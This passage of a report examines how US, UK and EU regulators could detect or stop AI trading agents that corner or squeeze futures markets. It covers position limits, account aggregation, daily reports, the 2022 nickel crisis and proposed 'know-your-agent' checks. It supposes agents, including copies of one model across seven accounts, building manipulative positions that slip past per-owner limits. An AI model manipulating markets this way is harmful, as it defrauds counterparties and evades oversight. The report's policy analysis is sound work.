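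The largest exception is for hedgers. A food company may exceed the cap if its futures stand in for purchases it expects to make and reduce the risks of its business. For hedges outside the CFTC's standard list, the company normally needs approval in advance, but if its needs rise suddenly, it may apply up to five business days after exceeding the cap. The CFTC won't penalize it for the excess during the review if it applied in good faith. Five business days could be long enough to complete a squeeze. A dishonest applicant could produce paperwork like Hamanaka's supply contracts with Global, and an agent trading for a real food company would not need to forge anything. The exemption lapses if a trader uses it to evade the limits "willfully", so intent matters again.

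### Which accounts count as one

The CFTC adds together all accounts in which a person controls the trading or owns at least 10%, as well as those of traders acting under an agreement, to stop people from getting around position limits by opening several accounts. CME Group's *Position Limits* applies the same test of control and ownership to the Chicago exchange's own limits.

Another clause covers a person who holds or controls several accounts or pools with "substantially identical trading strategies". It does not combine the accounts in case D, because each owner has only one, even if the AI agents trading them are copies of one model.

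The CFTC's staff have also largely stopped enforcing that clause. They won't recommend action against a trader who fails to add up such positions unless he is willfully evading the limits, as Ropes & Gray (2025) explains. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* traces the policy back to a 2017 letter. The version the CFTC (2022) announced was due to lapse by August 2025, but the current one lasts until the agency writes a new rule. The policy eases requirements that fund managers have called impractical. It would also let one person run the same agent in two funds without adding up the funds' positions, if no one could show that he meant to evade the cap.

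Case D could also fall under the rule on control. If one vendor's agent chose the trades for all seven customers, the CFTC could argue that the vendor "directly or indirectly controls trading" in their accounts. Their 17.5 million contracts would then count as the vendor's and total seven times the cap. An independent manager who trades for clients already has to keep the clients' combined positions within the limits.

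It is unclear when supplying software amounts to controlling trades. A broker whose built-in agent picks trades for its customers looks fairly close to a human manager, but a developer whose customer connects a general-purpose model and writes the instructions does not. The CFTC could settle this without a new law from Congress, because the words "directly or indirectly" come from its own rule.

### What the daily reports reveal

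Every day, US futures brokers and clearing members send the CFTC the positions of each customer above a reporting threshold. The agency has said these reports usually cover 70% to 90% of the open interest in a market. Brokers must also identify the people who own and control the accounts, including those that trade heavily during a day but end it with no position.

These reports are probably the best defense against an agent that disguises its buying, because splitting a purchase into a thousand small orders may fool other traders but doesn't change the total position. Ferruzzi's soybean position in 1989 was easy to notice even though its trades were hard to pick out among everyone else's. In cases A, B and C, the CFTC would see the agent's position the morning after it crossed the threshold, probably weeks before delivery.

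However, the reports cover futures and options, so they leave out most privately agreed deals and goods in storage. They would include the toy coffee trader's 300 contracts but not the 1,500 tonnes she owned. The CFTC can demand such information from a trader, but someone has to become suspicious first. The reports also arrive the next morning, too late to help against a squeeze as fast as the one in XPL.

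Other records identify who or what placed an order. CME, the Chicago exchange group, requires an operator ID with every electronic order. For an automated system, the ID points to the person or team responsible for running it, and a separate marker distinguishes automated orders from manual ones. These records help investigators connect thousands of orders to one program, as they had to do in Coscia's case. They give investigators someone to question but do not show what the program was trying to achieve.

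European investment firms report their trades to regulators by the end of the next working day. Each report must identify any algorithm that made the investment decision inside the firm or executed the trade. If a private customer's own agent makes the decision, the broker reports the customer as the decision-maker, so the agent may not appear in the report. Each firm also picks its own codes for its algorithms, so if seven firms ran copies of one model, a regulator would see seven unrelated codes.

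### Ordering one trader to cut back

A trader whose position exceeds a certain size, called the accountability level, must give the exchange information about it on request. The trader must also stop adding to the position, or reduce it "in an orderly manner", if the exchange says to. An exchange can act within hours, but unlike a fixed cap, this power depends on someone reading the reports and deciding to act.

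The Chicago Board of Trade used a blunter version against Ferruzzi. On 11 July 1989 it ordered every trader with a very large position in July soybeans to cut it by at least 20% a day. In cases A, B and C, the same order would cut 30 million contracts to about 15 million in three days, below the 17.3 million at which a squeeze becomes profitable. The exchange would therefore have to act at least three trading days before the agent could squeeze the shorts.

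In case D, a much smaller cut of 2% to each position would be enough, because the seven traders together hold only slightly more contracts than a profitable squeeze requires. But each owner is within his limit, so the exchange would have to treat the total as an emergency and explain why it had cut the positions of seven people who had broken no rule. A group of 12 traders at the cap would hold 30 million contracts, and the exchange would have to cut those positions by more than 40%.

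The London Metal Exchange, where Hamanaka cornered copper, has a rule that takes away the profit from a corner without forcing anyone to sell. A trader who holds at least half of the warehouse stock and contracts about to fall due must lend metal to the shorts at a capped premium. Above 90%, the trader can charge no premium. Hamanaka and Global held more than 90% in 1995, so under this rule the shorts could have borrowed their copper and waited for prices to fall. In case C, the rule would work even if the policy had learned to squeeze, because it could not withhold the supply it owned.

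### Measures that affect everyone

A clearing house can raise margins within a day, but that doesn't necessarily help the shorts. When the price is rising, they already pay out every day, and a higher margin forces some of them to buy back contracts sooner. If margins in the worked example doubled from $1 to $2 a contract, the agent would have to post another $30 million, which would strain its finances but probably not stop it.

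Liquidation-only trading, in which traders may close positions but not open them, has a similar weakness. The restriction hurt the Hunts in 1980 because they needed the price of silver to keep rising. An agent that already has its 30 million contracts doesn't need to buy more and can wait for delivery. The exchange would have to combine the restriction with an order to reduce the position.

The CFTC can also direct an exchange to act in an emergency, and the Commodity Exchange Act counts "threatened or actual market manipulations and corners" as emergencies. In March 1979 the agency used this power to halt trading in a Chicago wheat contract because it feared that a few traders with long positions would squeeze the market. The exchange persuaded a federal judge to block the order. An appeals court later ruled that judges could not second-guess the agency's finding of an emergency, but by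 then the contract had expired. The CFTC's legal position is therefore strong, but it has not used the power since 1980.

| Safeguard | How fast | Cases A, B and C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-month limit | Same day | Stops them, if the contract has one | Doesn't stop it |
| Adding up accounts | As long as it takes to find a link | Not needed | Works only if a vendor controls the trading |
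| Large-trader reports | Next morning | Reveal the position | Reveal seven positions, but no link |
| Operator IDs and algorithm codes | Mostly after the event | Help trace the program | Don't reveal a shared model |
| Order to cut the position | Hours to issue, days to carry out | Stops them with three trading days' notice | Works if the exchange declares an emergency |
| Higher margins | Within a day | Probably don't stop them | Probably don't stop it |
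| Liquidation-only trading | At once | Too late once the agent has its position | Too late once the seven have theirs |
| Cancelled trades | Hours | Can undo the squeeze, at a cost to honest traders | Same |

The limit is the only automatic protection, and cases A, B and C assume a contract without one. Everything else in the table depends on people noticing a problem and acting quickly, and the London Metal Exchange failed to do either in 2022.

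### Nickel, March 2022

On Friday 4 March 2022, nickel closed at about $29,000 a tonne. Early the following Tuesday, it traded above $100,000.

Tsingshan, a Chinese producer of nickel and stainless steel, had sold nickel short, partly to protect itself against a fall in the price of its own output. Press reports put its short position at more than 150,000 tonnes, roughly twice the amount of nickel in the exchange's warehouses. Only about 30,000 tonnes was in contracts on the exchange. Tsingshan had arranged the rest privately with banks, which hedged by selling on the exchange in their own names. The exchange could see that several banks had short positions, but not that many of these were hedges for trades with the same company. Much of Tsingshan's nickel was also of a type that the exchange did not accept for delivery.

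Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the price began to climb. Shorts had to post more margin every day, and some bought back contracts, which pushed the price up further. Nickel rose by two-thirds on Monday 7 March. This was a squeeze, but it doesn't appear to have been a corner, because the shorts' own purchases explain much of the rise.

Trading resumed at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. Until 7 a.m., the exchange had only fairly junior staff on duty, and it had not trained them to recognize a disorderly market or to wake anyone senior. The exchange's price bands, which automatically reject orders too far from the latest price, kept blocking orders. After traders complained, the staff widened the bands and then switched them off. The price passed $100,000 shortly after 6 a.m.

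Managers suspended trading at 8.15, then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. If the trades had stood, the clearing house would have had to demand almost $20 billion of margin that morning, and the exchange feared that several of its members would default. The cancellation protected the short sellers at the expense of traders who had sold them nickel at that morning's prices. Two of those traders, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, together sued for about $470 million. They lost in the High Court in 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in 2024.

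The London Metal Exchange did not resume nickel trading until 16 March 2022. In March 2025 the FCA fined it £9.2 million for inadequate systems and controls, its first fine of a UK exchange. The FCA thought that switching off the price bands had made the price rise faster.

After the crisis, the exchange limited daily price moves to 15% for its main metals and required members to report their customers' private positions every week. It had suggested similar reports in 2021, but members objected. A 15% limit would slow the squeeze in the worked example, where the price would need three days to rise from $10 to $14.75, giving exchange staff time to act. In June 2025 the exchange also introduced a temporary rule requiring traders to lend, at no premium, any holdings close to delivery that exceed the available stock. Under an FCA reform that took effect in July 2026, exchanges set the UK's position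 limits themselves and have more power to ask about positions held elsewhere.

Software trading for a bank's client could build a position as hard to see as Tsingshan's. The weekly reports make this harder in London metals, but they are too slow for a market where prices can triple in a weekend and a night. Retail brokers' agents mostly trade on exchanges, so the danger lies with large firms, whose agents may also negotiate private deals. The 2022 squeeze happened without AI, but if many traders with short positions had used agents that closed them at a fixed loss, the agents would have bought while the price was rising, at an hour when the people able to stop the market were asleep.

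### Exchanges that don't know their customers

At a US futures exchange, the CFTC can see who holds each large position, while other traders can't. On Hyperliquid, anyone can see the positions, but account owners don't have to prove who they are. Hyperliquid can cap the total position in a contract, but a limit per person does little if one person can open any number of accounts. After the JELLY squeeze, the validators used their one strong power and removed the contract.

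A program can still look for accounts that received money from the same source or trade at the same moments. It may find links that no broker's form would show, but it can also link strangers whose agents use the same model. In case D, its results would not show whether the accounts had one owner or seven.

US rules for crypto exchanges are still unsettled. In August 2026 CFTC chairman Michael Selig told an advisory committee that if Congress did not pass the CLARITY Act, a pending bill on digital assets, his staff would move quickly to propose rules under the agency's existing powers (Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026)). Unless those rules include limits per person and checks on who owns each account, US supervision would give the authorities someone to sue after a squeeze of this kind but little warning before it.

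### The rule the CFTC dropped

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required firms that sent algorithmic orders directly to an exchange to register with the agency, test their programs, put limits on their orders and keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly because a leak of the code could expose their most valuable property. They still objected to a revised proposal in 2016, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020.

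The CFTC replaced the plan with three short principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions caused by electronic trading, must check electronic orders against risk limits before they reach the market, and must promptly tell the CFTC about any serious disruption. These principles are suited to catching a faulty program that sends 10,000 orders by mistake. But a trader might corner a market entirely through modest, orderly purchases that would each pass every check.

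Regulation AT would have done more in case C if the owner were a trading firm, because registration would have given the firm a duty to supervise. It would not have reached the retail customers who began connecting agents in 2026, because they trade through a broker. The CFTC would not have learned much from reading the source code, because a learned policy's behavior is determined by its trained weights, not the code that runs it.

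WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the chair, Selig, has suggested the CFTC may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice. It also reports that the agency has been meeting firms that want to build models into trading software. Selig has said he doesn't want to stifle innovation.

### Know your agent

The CFTC (2026) devoted the first of its Frontier Forums, a new series of public meetings, to AI and "agentic finance". Selig asked there who would be responsible for a rogue agent, giving the example of a refrigerator that earns income on holdings of the cryptocurrency ether and spends it on groceries. He also asked whether its developer would have to register and how a regulator could find the customer behind its trades. According to EconoTimes, he said this is difficult because the present rules assume that regulators can identify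 each market participant and its role.

Selig also floated "know-your-agent" checks, like the identity checks brokers already run on their customers. He did not propose specific wording, and the meeting's agenda listed subjects for discussion, including whether the CFTC's rules apply to agents' trades at all (EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026)).

The usefulness of such a check depends on what it records. The owner's name would add little in cases A, B and C, because the broker already has it. The name would matter more, like the sponsors that the AFM wants on record, when an agent works through other agents or trades on an exchange like Hyperliquid. In case D, the useful information is which model each account runs and who supplies it. If brokers reported that, an exchange could add up positions by model as well as by owner, and it would see that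 accounts running one supplier's software hold 17.5 million contracts.

That total would work better as an alarm that prompts the exchange to look at the accounts before delivery than as a limit. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so under a limit thousands of unconnected customers would share one allowance, and a large customer could use it up. The records would never be complete, because an agent that operates an ordinary trading screen through a web browser may look like a person to the broker.

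Selig acknowledged that agents built on similar models might trade in correlated ways, and that their speed could make surveillance harder. According to EconoTimes, he also thought agents could give small traders and businesses risk-management tools that only institutions have now. He may be right on both points, and a register of models would not prevent agents from providing those tools.

### Fewer people, more software

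The CFTC has taken on these problems while shrinking. It lost about a fifth of its staff in the 2025 fiscal year, and by April 2026 Selig was its only commissioner, although the law provides for five. When members of Congress asked whether the agency could manage its growing workload with so many vacancies, he said it would not slow its rulemaking or enforcement and was using AI to make up for some of its limited resources (PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026)). In October he told an audience in Washington that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

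The CFTC has not published figures on how well these tools work. In 2014, Golmohammadi, Zaiane and Díaz tested several learning programs on trading data for US shares, including shares from manipulation cases that the SEC had brought. The best program flagged 89% of the manipulated samples and 17% of the honest ones.

A false-alarm rate of 17% is unworkable when manipulation is rare. If a regulator checked 100,000 samples, 100 of which involved manipulation, the program would flag 89 of those and about 17,000 honest ones, or roughly 190 false alarms for every real case it caught. To bring this down to one false alarm per real case, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest sample in a thousand. The program is old, and current systems are probably much better, but they also need a very low false-alarm rate because manipulation is rare. The training data is also a problem because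 its only examples of manipulation are cases that were caught.

More recent figures mostly measure time saved. Nasdaq reported in 2024 that analysts who tried a generative-AI assistant estimated that it shortened their investigations by about a third. Faster investigations help an understaffed agency, but the estimate doesn't show whether the analysts reached the right answer more often.

Corners should be easier to find than most kinds of manipulation because they need such a large position. A spoofer's orders can be hard to tell from millions of honest ones, but few accounts ever hold more than the deliverable supply close to expiry. An exchange can list those accounts every morning with a spreadsheet, and most will belong to known hedgers. AI could help more with tasks a spreadsheet can't do, such as estimating how much of a good is really available or noticing that separately owned accounts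 have begun to buy and hold in step. The results of both tasks are uncertain, and someone at the exchange still has to decide, with perhaps three trading days left, whether to order a customer to sell.
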